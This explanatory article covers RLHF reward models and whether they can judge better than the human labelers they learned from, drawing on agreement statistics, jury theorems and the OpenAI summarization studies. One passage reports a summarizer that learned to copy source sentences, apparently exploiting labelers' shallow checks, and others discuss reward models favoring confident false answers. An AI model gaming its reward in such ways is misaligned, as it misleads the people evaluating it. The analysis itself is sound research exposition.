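# Reward models that judge better than the human labelers who trained them

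## What a reward model learns, and what it means to judge better than a labeler

A reward model takes a prompt and an AI system's output, such as a summary or a chatbot's reply, and returns a single number that estimates how much people would favor that output. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which a language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. RLHF, which ChatGPT made famous, is now one of several training stages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) says it is used mainly for matters of style and preference that are hard to quantify.

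The scores come from the choices of people, known as labelers, whom developers pay to pick the better of two outputs. Labelers get tired, misread things and disagree with one another. In some studies of summarization and of AI assistants, the reward model matched the judgment of researchers, or of a panel of labelers, about as often as a single labeler did, or a little more often. One might have expected a model that learned from labelers' choices to be, at best, as good a judge as they are. The margins are small, and how much they mean depends on what the model learns and on what "better" means when there is no known correct answer.

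### From a choice to a score

Each training example consists of a prompt, two outputs and a labeler's choice between them. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the prompt was a Reddit post and the outputs were two short summaries of it. The team collected 64,832 such comparisons. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers (labelers hired through online marketplaces) chatted with an AI assistant and picked one of two replies at each turn. In Anthropic's papers, a reward model is called a "preference model".

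To build the model, Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model that could already write summaries and added a small final layer that outputs one number. The rule that ties these numbers to choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each output has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge picking output A over output B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Lambert writes each strength as e raised to a score. With a as the score of A and b as the score of B, the rule becomes:

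P(A chosen) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a labeler chooses A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters.

Training uses the pairwise loss to measure how badly a prediction missed. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, it is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B. Each comparison pushes the chosen output's score up and the rejected output's score down, with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the other outcome. That strength is 0.27 if the labeler picked A and 0.73 if the labeler picked B, so the surprising label pushes almost three times as hard as the expected one.

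If 73 of every 100 labelers would choose A on pairs of this kind, the scores stop moving at a difference of 1, where the 73 pushes of 0.27 in one direction balance the 27 pushes of 0.73 in the other. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of labelers who would choose A. Training therefore teaches the model to predict labelers' choices, and quality affects the scores only as far as labelers recognize it. Bai and colleagues checked such predictions on comparisons outside the training data. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons predicted the frequencies very well, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident.

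The training data do not contain that share, however. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair, because a second opinion on an old pair costs as much as a first opinion on a new one. Only 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a pool that several labelers shared. In Anthropic's chat interface, the crowdworker holding the conversation made the choice. Most pairs therefore have only one person's judgment, and the loss gives a mistake the same weight as a careful choice. If the model ends up near the majority view, it does so by generalizing across many similar pairs that different people judged.

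### Agreement rates and three comparisons

Without an answer key, researchers compare judges by their agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two judges choose the same output. Guessing between two outputs gives a rate of 50%. On one set of summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% ± 2% of the time, where ± marks the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. The agreement rate between two labelers is called inter-annotator agreement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% ± 1.5% for the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3% ± 1.3% for a separate group who had produced none.

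An agreement rate means little by itself, since it depends heavily on how hard the pairs are. In the summarization project, labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Showing that the model judges better than a labeler therefore requires comparing two agreement rates, preferably on the same pairs. People make this comparison in three ways, and the results are easy to confuse.

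The researcher comparison tests whether the model agrees with a researcher more often than a labeler does. Bai and colleagues found that, on about 320 test samples, their largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more than the crowdworkers did. A clear win would mean the model is closer to the developers' intended standard than the people hired to apply it. This is the most informative of the three designs because the reference judge (the person or panel whose choice counts as the standard) comes from outside the pool of people who supplied the labels. But researchers can make the same errors as labelers, and the comparison will count those shared errors as agreement.

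The labeler comparison tests whether the model agrees with a labeler more often than another labeler does. Winning is a weaker achievement than it sounds, because the second labeler makes random mistakes and a model that has learned the usual choice does not. A win shows that the model predicts labelers well, and that a model's performance can exceed inter-annotator agreement, which people sometimes assume is a ceiling. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites an example from other labeling work, in which models scored 67% and humans 57% on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses.

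The panel comparison tests whether the model agrees with the majority choice of several labelers on a pair more often than a single labeler does. Stiennon and colleagues call this panel a labeler ensemble. Voting removes some of the noise. Where they had enough shared pairs, taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. A model that matches the panel more often than an individual labeler does is closer to what labelers as a group would choose, provided that the panel excludes that individual's own vote, as it did in their study.

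It is harder to know whether the panel comparison is also evidence of correctness. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that a model's agreement with a panel can serve as a lower bound on its true accuracy if, where the panel is wrong, the model chooses the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. With only two options, the model must be right on more than half of the items that the panel gets wrong. That is plausible if the panel's mistakes are accidental, but much less so if most labelers make the same mistakes, because the model learned from labelers.

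A reward model can do better than the labelers on one of these comparisons and worse on another, so "the reward model beats the labelers" is unclear unless we specify the comparison. In the summarization study's agreement tables, no difference of any of the three kinds is clearly larger than sampling error.

### Why researchers serve as the standard

Stiennon and colleagues explicitly use their own judgment as the reference. They define the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier project in which researchers and labelers often disagreed. On four-way choices, where guessing gives 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the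 time but with labelers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. The models in such a project learn to produce what the labelers prefer, and the researchers do not like the results.

The summarization team trained its labelers, gave them regular feedback and kept those who passed a threshold for speed and agreement. This probably improved the data, but it complicates the comparison with researchers a little, because the labels already lean toward the researchers' taste and a model can learn that taste from them. Bai and colleagues instead let crowdworkers apply their own idea of helpfulness, did not select them for agreement, and found afterwards that crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. Some of that disagreement must be error, but some may be a difference in taste, and a model that agrees with the researchers on those pairs has not obviously corrected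 anything.

Researchers are not a consistent standard either. In the summarization project, they agreed with each other 73% ± 4% of the time, no more often than labelers agreed with them. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that many of the initial disagreements were oversights, though discussion also gives people a reason to defer. Even a flawless judge would therefore fall well short of 100% agreement with any single researcher, so an agreement rate of 78% does not mean that the model is wrong 22% of the time.

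Some pairs may have no right answer. Stiennon and colleagues give an example, picked to illustrate the difficulty, of two summaries of a post whose writer dreads bursting into tears while shopping for a wedding dress. One summary says that she doubts whether to try on dresses at all, which the post does not quite say, but it also covers her worries about her bridal party. The other is entirely accurate but misses most of the post. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of an answer that one user likes for its detail and another finds too verbose. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a growing body of research in which researchers doubt that every item has one true label. Lambert notes that even on factual questions, the chosen answer is only the better of the two, and both may be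 wrong.

The researcher's choice is therefore a standard that someone set for a reason, and any improvement is measured by that standard. Stiennon and colleagues thought it would likely be inappropriate to treat researchers' labels as the gold standard on tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. They preferred that the people affected by the model help define good behavior.

### Random and systematic errors

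Measured against a given standard, labelers make two kinds of mistakes, and a model is much more likely to avoid one kind than the other. A random error is one that most other labelers would not make on the same pair, such as skimming the post or clicking the wrong button. A systematic error is one that most labelers make on the same kind of pair. Bai and colleagues, for example, did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred replies with broken web links. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people who judge language models' answers favor assertiveness over factual accuracy, which is hard to check without outside help.

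In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that as labels accumulate, independent effects that scatter around a stable preference average out, while effects that push labels in one direction remain, even if no labeler ever influenced another. Their paper is about labelers' stress and fatigue, and its account of that particular bias is a hypothesis, but the statistical argument is general.

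Denoising means learning what most labelers would choose, so that random errors cancel and systematic errors remain. It can make a model a better judge than the average labeler without the model having any information that labelers as a group lack. It can also make a model a worse judge than the average labeler. If 70% of labelers fall for a certain kind of confident false answer, a model that has perfectly learned the majority's choice will prefer that kind of answer every time, even though 30% of labelers would catch the error.

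Weak-to-strong generalization means that a stronger model performs better than the weaker supervisor whose labels it learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for experiments in which small language models supervised larger ones. Read literally, the definition also covers denoising, but the paper stresses that its supervisors' errors depended on the item and were much harder to deal with than uniform noise. The more ambitious hope behind the work is that a strong model already understands the task well from its earlier training, so that flawed labels only need to bring out what it knows. The fear is that the model will instead learn to imitate the supervisor, including its systematic errors, wherever those errors are easy to learn.

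One of Anthropic's test items asks how a US presidential election works. One reply admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other gives a polished explanation with errors, including the claim that there are 270 electors in total, when 270 is the number needed to win. Bai and colleagues rated the honest reply as better, but their preference models scored the polished one much higher. This does not clearly show that the models inherited a mistake from labelers, because people wrote both replies and the models had learned only from machine-written text. But if most labelers would also pick the polished reply, averaging their choices would not help. The model would have to depart from its labels and use something else, such as facts about elections it had learned before training on them. The small advantages in the published studies may come only from averaging out labelers' mistakes,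 or reward models may also correct some of the mistakes that most labelers share.

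## Theory: why a model can beat each labeler it learned from

### Agreement when nobody knows the right answer

Take a single pair of outputs and let π be the share of labelers in some large pool who would choose output A. Draw two labelers at random. Both choose A with probability π × π, and both choose B with probability (1 − π) × (1 − π), so they agree with probability

π² + (1 − π)²

If 80% of the pool would choose A, this comes to 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%.

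If a model replaces one labeler and always gives the majority's choice, it agrees with the other labeler whenever that labeler sides with the majority. This happens with probability max(π, 1 − π), or 80% here. The extra 12 points come from the 20% of cases in which the replaced labeler would have chosen B. In those cases, the model agrees with the other labeler 80% of the time, while the replaced labeler would have agreed only 20% of the time.

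The model's rate is never lower than the labelers', whatever π is. To prove it, write m for the size of the majority, meaning the larger of π and 1 − π, so that m is at least one half. Two labelers agree with probability

m × m + (1 − m) × (1 − m)

Since 1 − m is no larger than m, changing the last factor from (1 − m) to m cannot lower the total. The total becomes m × m + (1 − m) × m, which equals m, the model's rate. The gap between the two rates is (1 − m)(2m − 1). It is zero when labelers are unanimous or evenly split, and it peaks at 12.5 percentage points when they split three to one. Because the inequality holds on every pair, it holds on average over any set of pairs.

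The proof assumes that the two labelers come from the same pool and do not confer, but not that either output is better. For example, if the labelers were choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, a model that always picked the more popular flavor would still agree with them more often than they agree with each other.

A reward model gets this advantage from the way researchers read its scores. It may give A only a 73% chance, but researchers count the higher-scoring output as its choice when they compare it with people, so it chooses A every time. If it instead chose A at random 73% of the time, it would agree with labelers exactly as often as another labeler does.

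Real models don't always match the majority, and the same algebra shows how often they must do so to beat a labeler. Suppose a model gives the majority's choice on a fraction c of the pairs with majority size m. It agrees with a random labeler at the rate c × m + (1 − c) × (1 − m), which exceeds the rate between two labelers only if c is greater than m. The model must therefore match the majority more than 80% of the time on pairs that split 80 to 20, and more than 95% of the time on pairs that split 95 to 5. In the second case, even matching it every time would put the model's agreement rate only 4.5 percentage points above the labelers' rate. Models therefore have the most to gain on pairs where people disagree substantially but there is still a clear majority.

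### Adding correct answers

Suppose now that every pair has a correct answer. On 80% of pairs, the ordinary pairs, 75% of labelers choose it. The other 20% are trap pairs, where something misleads people, such as a confident false answer next to a hesitant true one. Only 30% of labelers are right on these. A labeler is then right on 66% of all pairs (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.30).

A model that perfectly copies the majority is right on every ordinary pair and wrong on every trap pair, so it scores 80%. It judges much better than the average labeler, even though it repeats all of the labelers' systematic errors.

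The table compares a labeler, the majority copy and a flawless model that is right on every pair.

| Judge | Correct answers | Agreement with a random labeler | Agreement with the majority of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labeler | 66% | 61.6% | 74% |
| Majority copy | 80% | 74% | 100% |
| Flawless model | 100% | 66% | 80% |

Both models agree with labelers more often than labelers agree with each other, so both would win the labeler comparison, the copy by a wider margin. The flawless model agrees with a labeler only when the labeler is right, which is 66% of the time. The copy also agrees with labelers on the trap pairs, where 70% of them make the same mistake it does. Ranking the two models by agreement would therefore favor the worse one, and a bigger panel would widen the copy's lead from 8 points to 20.

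An agreement rate between these values is just as ambiguous. A model that agrees with labelers 70% of the time could be a majority copy that flips its answer at random on about 8% of pairs, which would make it right 75% of the time. It could also be a model that judges every ordinary pair and half of the traps correctly, which would make it right 90% of the time.

Which model scores higher depends on the reference judge. The copy and the flawless model give identical answers on ordinary pairs, so their agreement rates can differ only on the trap pairs. The flawless model scores higher only if the reference judge is right on more than half of those. A researcher who judged 60% of the trap pairs correctly would agree with the flawless model 4 points more often than with the copy, while one who was fooled as often as the labelers would agree more often with the copy, by the same 8 points. Collecting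 more labels from the original pool therefore cannot show which of the two models one has.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The idea that a majority can be right more often than its individual members is much older than machine learning. In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. He assumed that each voter has the same probability of being right, that it is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties).

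The average labeler in the example is right 66% of the time. A panel of three is right 71.8% of the time and a panel of five 75.0%, but accuracy levels off at 80% as the panel grows. An average accuracy above one half is therefore not enough for Condorcet's theorem to guarantee that a large panel will almost never be wrong.

Labelers' votes are not independent, even when no labeler influences another. If one labeler gets a pair right, the pair is more likely to be an ordinary one, so the chance that a second labeler also gets it right rises from 66% to 71%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are independent as long as voters do not affect one another. Voters share evidence, language and ways of thinking, and these common causes make them right or wrong together. A confident false answer is a common cause for all the labelers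 who read it.

Labelers' choices become independent again if we consider one pair at a time, because two people drawn at random from the pool choose separately once the pair is fixed. But Condorcet also assumed competence, meaning that each labeler is right more than half the time. On a trap pair each is right less than half the time, so a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fundamental tension between the two assumptions, since independence is plausible only when many circumstances are taken as given, and competence only when few are.

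Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that lets voters' competence vary with the circumstances. It requires any level of competence above one half to be at least as common as the level equally far below it, so 70% must be at least as common as 30%. The majority's accuracy then approaches the probability that the circumstances are not misleading, with neutral circumstances counting half. The labeling example does not quite meet this condition, since labelers are right 30% of the time on some pairs and 70% of the time on none. The limit still follows from independence within each pair, and here it is 80%, the share of ordinary pairs.

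### How single labels can add up to a vote

In Condorcet's jury theorem, all the voters answer the same question, but most of a reward model's training pairs have only one label, so the model has to predict which response a majority of labelers would have preferred.

A reward model can judge better than each labeler it learned from because pairs resemble one another. Suppose 100 labelers each judge a different pair of summaries of a Reddit post asking for advice. In each pair, only one summary includes the poster's question, and 75 labelers choose that one. If the model's score depends only on whether the question is included, the model has a single adjustable number for all 100 pairs, which 75 labels push up and 25 push down. Training settles on the value that gives a predicted probability of 75%, which is a score difference of about 1.1. The model then prefers the summary with the question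 in every pair, including the 25 where the labeler chose the other one. The majority outweighs the stray choices across pairs, much as it would within one pair if many people had judged it.

A real reward model has an enormous number of parameters, and the features it uses are rarely so easy to name. It is also flexible enough that it might memorize individual labels, including the mistakes. But to the extent that it scores similar pairs by shared features, its scores work like a vote among labelers who never saw the same pair.

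A majority vote is reliable only with enough labels. If 75% of labelers would favor one side of a feature, nine labels are enough to put the majority on that side 95% of the time. If only 55% would, it takes about 270. The model is therefore most likely to end up on the wrong side when labelers are almost evenly split. This hardly matters for agreement, because the less popular choice still agrees with 45% of labelers instead of 55%. But it can matter a lot for correctness, since the model may then be wrong on a whole class of pairs that slightly more than half of labelers get right.

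Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved a formal guarantee for this idea. Their algorithm trains a model on noisy labels, estimates each labeler's reliability from how often the labeler and the model disagree, and then retrains the model with the labels reweighted. When each example has one label and all labelers err at the same rate ρ, their bound on the model's excess error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels and grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)². That factor is 4 when labelers err 25% of the time and 100 when they err 45% of the time, so the bound guarantees little when the error rate is close to 50%.

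By the same bound, if labelers are right at least 82.5% of the time, a fixed labeling budget is better spent on one label each for as many examples as possible than on several labels each for fewer. In experiments, single labels also gave better results when labelers were much less accurate. In one simulation, one label per image gave the lowest error even though only about a fifth of the labelers were reliable and the rest guessed at random among ten kinds of image. The result held for real crowdsourced labels from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday objects.

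Two features of this work limit what it implies for reward models. First, the advantage of single labels depended on the algorithm. With a more conventional method, which could not estimate reliability from single labels, the simulated model improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. Second, the theory assumes that a labeler's chance of error depends on the correct answer but not on the particular item, which rules out trap pairs.

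Pooling labels inside the model also doesn't always extract as much from them as an explicit vote would. *Quantity vs Quality* (2022) compared two networks that received the same labels, several per example. One trained on every raw label, and the other on the majority label for each example. The majority-label network did better at every noise level, apparently because the other had to learn to ignore many wrong labels.

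Voting first also discards information about how strongly labelers agreed, since a 5–4 split and a 9–0 split produce the same majority label. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, compared the two approaches mathematically. Using all the labels makes learning faster and well-calibrated probabilities easier to get, as long as the method's assumptions match the way labelers actually choose. A method that uses only majority labels learns more slowly but tolerates wrong assumptions. Reward model training assumes that the Bradley-Terry rule describes labelers reasonably well. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness models predicted the frequency of choices very well, which is some evidence that this assumption can hold.

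### Errors that follow a feature

More data fixes errors caused by too few votes, but not systematic errors tied to a recognizable feature, such as a confident tone. If labelers favor a confident tone, the model learns to favor it too, just as it learned from the other labels to favor including the poster's question. More labels with the same bias only reinforce the mistake.

The harm depends on whether the model can tell the trap pairs from the ordinary ones. In the example, suppose a model can recognize the correct answer but cannot detect the traps. Across all the pairs, labelers chose the correct answer 66% of the time, so the model learns to prefer the correct answer everywhere. Because it cannot treat the traps differently, it does not learn the labelers' systematic error, and it is right on every pair, including the fifth on which most labelers were wrong.

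The example assumes that the model can already recognize correctness, which is the hardest part. It also assumes that the model is unable to detect whatever misleads people, although confidence, length and polish are often easier to detect than truth. Determining whether real reward models are ever in this position requires experiments and the theory of weak-to-strong generalization.

A model can also lack a feature that labelers use sensibly. If labelers notice that a summary misses a joke but the model can't detect this, it will treat pairs that differ in this way as if they were the same, and will mispredict the majority's choice on some of them. More labels don't fix this either, and the labelers may then agree with one another more often than the model agrees with them.

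### The same effect among psychologists

Psychologists found a version of this effect decades before reward models existed, on a task where they could check the answers. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists had rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed from their scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the questionnaire scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

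When Goldberg compared the equations' and the psychologists' predictions with the diagnoses, 25 of the 29 equations were more accurate than the psychologists they modeled. The margin was small, with a correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses for the typical equation and 0.28 for the typical psychologist. Even when Goldberg fitted the equations on only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% of the equations were still more accurate than their psychologist.

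Goldberg's algebra splits the difference into a gain and a loss. An equation always gives the same answer to the same scores, while a person's answers can vary from day to day. For the typical psychologist, removing this inconsistency produced a gain of about 0.07. But psychologists sometimes picked up on real patterns that a linear equation cannot express, and missing these produced a loss of about 0.05.

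The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and an equation fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the equation had little left to remove and still lost the subtler patterns. This is what we would expect if the equations only removed noise. Goldberg also quoted Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's 1965 warning that if the judges share misconceptions about what the information means, a model of their judgments will reproduce them.

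The average did not beat every psychologist, as the most accurate one reached 0.39. The theory compares a model with a randomly drawn labeler, and an unusually good labeler can be better than both the majority and a model that copies the majority perfectly.

Later studies mostly agree with Goldberg. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies in fields such as medicine, business and education. Models of human judges were more accurate than the judges on 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07 in correlation. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, perhaps because novices are less consistent, but Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that expertise makes a difference.

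### The belief that labelers' agreement is a ceiling

Inter-annotator agreement does not cap how well a model can do, so it is odd that many researchers in language processing have believed it does. Their intuition is easy to sympathize with, because if people agree on the answer no more than 70% of the time, it is hard to see how a machine could be right more often.

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the source of the belief that agreement between human labelers limits how well a machine can perform. They searched the literature themselves and also hired a professional search service. They found six papers that stated the belief outright, some by leading researchers in the field, but none that cited evidence for it. In one of the six, Philip Resnik and Jimmy Lin wrote that human agreement "defines the upper limit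 on our ability to measure automated performance". That claim is easier to defend than a limit on performance itself, because labelers' choices can't show that a model is right where the labelers share a mistake.

Boguslav and Cohen then looked for counterexamples and found 20 systems in six papers that scored above inter-annotator agreement. The tasks included spotting medical terms in clinical notes, detecting lies in courtroom testimony and catching misplaced stress in spoken German. For these systems, the median agreement between people was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836. One sound counterexample is enough to refute the claim that agreement is an upper limit on system scores. But because the search targeted systems that exceeded agreement, it does not show how often this happens. Among the systems that fell short, the median score was 0.59.

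Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found that the belief persisted in later papers in prominent journals, including an earlier one of Richie's own, and in university lectures and the slides of a well-known textbook. They also give an example of its practical effect. In 2015 a team built SimLex-999, a new set of word-similarity judgments, partly because models had reached the supposed ceiling on the older sets, though researchers might still have learned more from those sets.

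Richie and colleagues tested this by simulating two labelers and a model. Each item was a random number x, and each labeler called it positive with probability 1/(1 + e^−x), so large numbers were usually labeled positive and numbers near zero were toss-ups. One labeler labeled the first 500 training items and the other labeled the remaining 500. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on these labels. Both labelers and the model then judged the same 100 new items, and the researchers repeated the procedure 100 times.

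The model's F1 score was 0.67 against the labelers, while the labelers' score against each other was 0.58. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, the figures were 0.35 and 0.16. These are close to the expected kappas that the inequality predicts in this set-up, which are 0.35 for a model that always matches the majority and 0.17 for two labelers. The model learned the majority's choice on nearly every item from only a thousand single labels, because all the items shared one feature.

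A second experiment added four complications. In some runs, the researchers gave the labelers opposite biases, so that one was readier to say "positive" than the other. They varied how consistent the labelers were. They let the labelers use a second number that was hidden from the model. In half of the runs, they made the model choose at random according to its predicted probabilities instead of always giving the most probable answer. The model beat inter-annotator agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations of these settings. Seven of the eight failures came when the model chose at random. The other came when the labelers had no bias, were very consistent and relied heavily on the hidden number.

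In one scenario that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, the model still beat the labelers even though they had a respectable kappa of 0.61, slightly different biases and a little information that the model lacked. Larger differences between the labelers increased its lead, because the model learned a compromise between their two biases that put it closer to each labeler than they were to each other.

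These biases pointed in opposite directions, so a compromise could cancel them, unlike the systematic errors that matter for trap pairs. If both labelers had been biased in the same direction, the model would have learned their bias, and its agreement with them would have been no lower. This mistake would not have shown up in the simulation because, like the inequality, it includes no correct answers.

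### What agreement does limit

Low agreement is still a bad sign for a model, which may be one reason the belief has lasted. In the first simulation, models tended to score higher in runs where labelers agreed more, with a correlation of 0.48. Boguslav and Cohen found the same tendency in published systems, whether or not those systems beat the labelers. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that models predicting individual labelers' answers made larger errors on people who disagreed more with the others. This disagreement mattered more than how much training data each person had supplied.

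A ceiling on agreement with labelers does exist, but it is higher than inter-annotator agreement. No judge can agree with a random labeler more often than the majority copy does, which in the running example is 74% of the time. When there are two options, one can even calculate a limit from the labelers' agreement rate. If two labelers agree at rate R, then no judge can agree with a random labeler at a rate above

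(1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2

For R = 68%, this gives 80%, as in the opening example. The limit is exact when every pair has the same split and slightly too high when the splits vary. In the 80/20 example, where R = 61.6%, it gives 74.1%, while the true maximum is 74%.

The same limit applies to the labelers' own accuracy, because a labeler's accuracy is the rate at which a flawless judge would agree with that labeler. Labelers who agree with each other only 61.6% of the time can therefore be right at most about 74% of the time. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* derives a looser limit, the square root of the agreement rate, and uses it to test whether models outperform people. Neither limit applies to a model's accuracy, so a model that learned from these labelers could in principle be right on every pair.

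## The summarization studies

### Labelers who rewarded copying

A year before Stiennon and colleagues published their results, an OpenAI team with some of the same members trained reward models on labels that it came to distrust. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), labelers hired through Scale AI chose among four outputs, picking the happiest continuation of a passage of fiction for one task and the best summary of a Reddit post for another.

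Kaufmann and colleagues describe this earlier project, reporting that researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of choices but with labelers on only 38% for continuations and 46% for summaries. Those figures match the main text of the project's paper. But the appendix gives 38% ± 2% and 46% ± 2% as the rates of agreement between two labelers, and 44% ± 5% and 38% ± 5% as the rates between a researcher and a labeler. The main text probably took its numbers from the wrong row. In both versions, labelers agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other. If the appendix is right, labelers also agreed with each other about summaries more often than they agreed with researchers. That 8-point gap is only one and a half times its sampling error, so it may be due to chance, but it is consistent with what happened next.

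The team used the reward model to train a summarizer (a language model that writes summaries), which learned to copy whole sentences from the original text. It did so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers preferred its output to human-written summaries in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the original text just as much.

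Copying did have an advantage in accuracy. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries of each kind, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. But they did not think accuracy explained why labelers preferred copied text to summaries written by people. They suspected that some labelers were mainly checking for copying, which is quick and easy. By the researchers' standard, this was a systematic error, and a reward model that predicted these labelers perfectly would have repeated it.

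### Training labelers to judge like researchers

Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into the labels. They first made many comparisons themselves, discussed disagreements with a small group of labelers, and wrote instructions for a larger group. The instructions gave the most weight to how well a summary represents the post and the least to whether it matches the post's style. New labelers went through paid training, and on some comparisons they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why.

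For each comparison, labelers wrote down what they took the summaries to mean before they saw the post. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then recorded their choice on a nine-point scale that ran from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. The researchers answered labelers' questions in a chat room, held office hours, sometimes judged the same pairs themselves, and dismissed the weakest performers. Most batches also included a standard type of comparison, between human-written summaries and those of a baseline model, to check whether the labelers' preferences drifted, and the team found little drift. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company's account of the project, lists this close monitoring among the main changes from its earlier work.

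On Reddit posts, sentences copied from the text now scored poorly. On news articles, labelers still preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary, and this time the researchers looked into why. In 20 of the 143 cases they examined, labelers had favored the opening sentences by a wide margin. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point, and ten added information not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been reasonable. Some of what looked like labeler error on news articles in 2019 may therefore have been due to faulty reference summaries.

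About two-thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships. The researchers used the 64,832 comparisons to train reward models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Because the results varied with the random starting point and the order of the data, they trained each model three to ten times and kept the version that did best on comparisons held out from training.

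To choose that version, the researchers used only labels given with enough confidence that they expected to agree with 80% of them. Their judgments therefore had some influence on which model they kept, although the model never trained on a filtered set. None of the posts used for this choice appeared in the published evaluations.

### Agreement on one set of Reddit summaries

The most informative agreement figures come from pairs in which the same small summarizer, with 1.3 billion parameters, wrote both summaries, so a judge can't score well just by recognizing which of two summarizers is better. Stiennon and colleagues published agreement rates between researchers and reward models only for these pairs.

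| Judge | With a researcher | With a labeler | With a panel majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 73.4% ± 4.1% | 77.7% ± 2.1% | 84.4% ± 3.3% |
| Labeler | 77.7% ± 2.1% | 68.6% ± 1.7% | 74.4% ± 2.0% |
| Panel majority | 84.4% ± 3.3% | 74.4% ± 2.0% | n/a |
| 6.7B reward model | 78.0% ± 3.9% | 70.8% ± 1.8% | 72.5% ± 3.8% |
| 1.3B reward model | 72.2% ± 4.5% | 65.8% ± 2.0% | 71.0% ± 3.9% |
| Rule: pick the longer summary | 55.5% ± 4.3% | 54.4% ± 1.3% | 60.6% ± 4.0% |

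The larger model agreed with researchers 0.3 percentage points more often than a labeler did, which is effectively a tie. If the two standard errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is 4.4 points. The model's own standard error of 3.9% suggests about 110 comparisons, so a 0.3-point lead amounts to less than one comparison. Testing the model and the labeler on the same pairs could reduce the error, but a lead this small would still mean very little.

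The model also agreed with labelers 2.2 points more often than labelers agreed with each other, with an error of 2.5 points. It agreed with the panel majority 1.9 points less often than a labeler did, with an error of 4.3 points. None of the three comparisons shows a clear winner. The smaller model scored below the labelers on all three.

The panel majority, by contrast, agreed with researchers 6.4 points more often than the larger model and 6.7 points more often than a single labeler. The errors on those differences are 5.1 and 3.9 points, so the panel's advantage is likely but not certain. The larger model did learn far more than a crude rule. In agreement with researchers, it beat the rule of picking the longer summary by 22.5 points and ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, by about 19 points.

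The model's 78.0% is not directly comparable with the labelers' figure for the whole training set, because the two were measured on different pairs. Over that set, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% ± 3% of the time, and the 5-point gap could come entirely from a difference in the pairs' difficulty.

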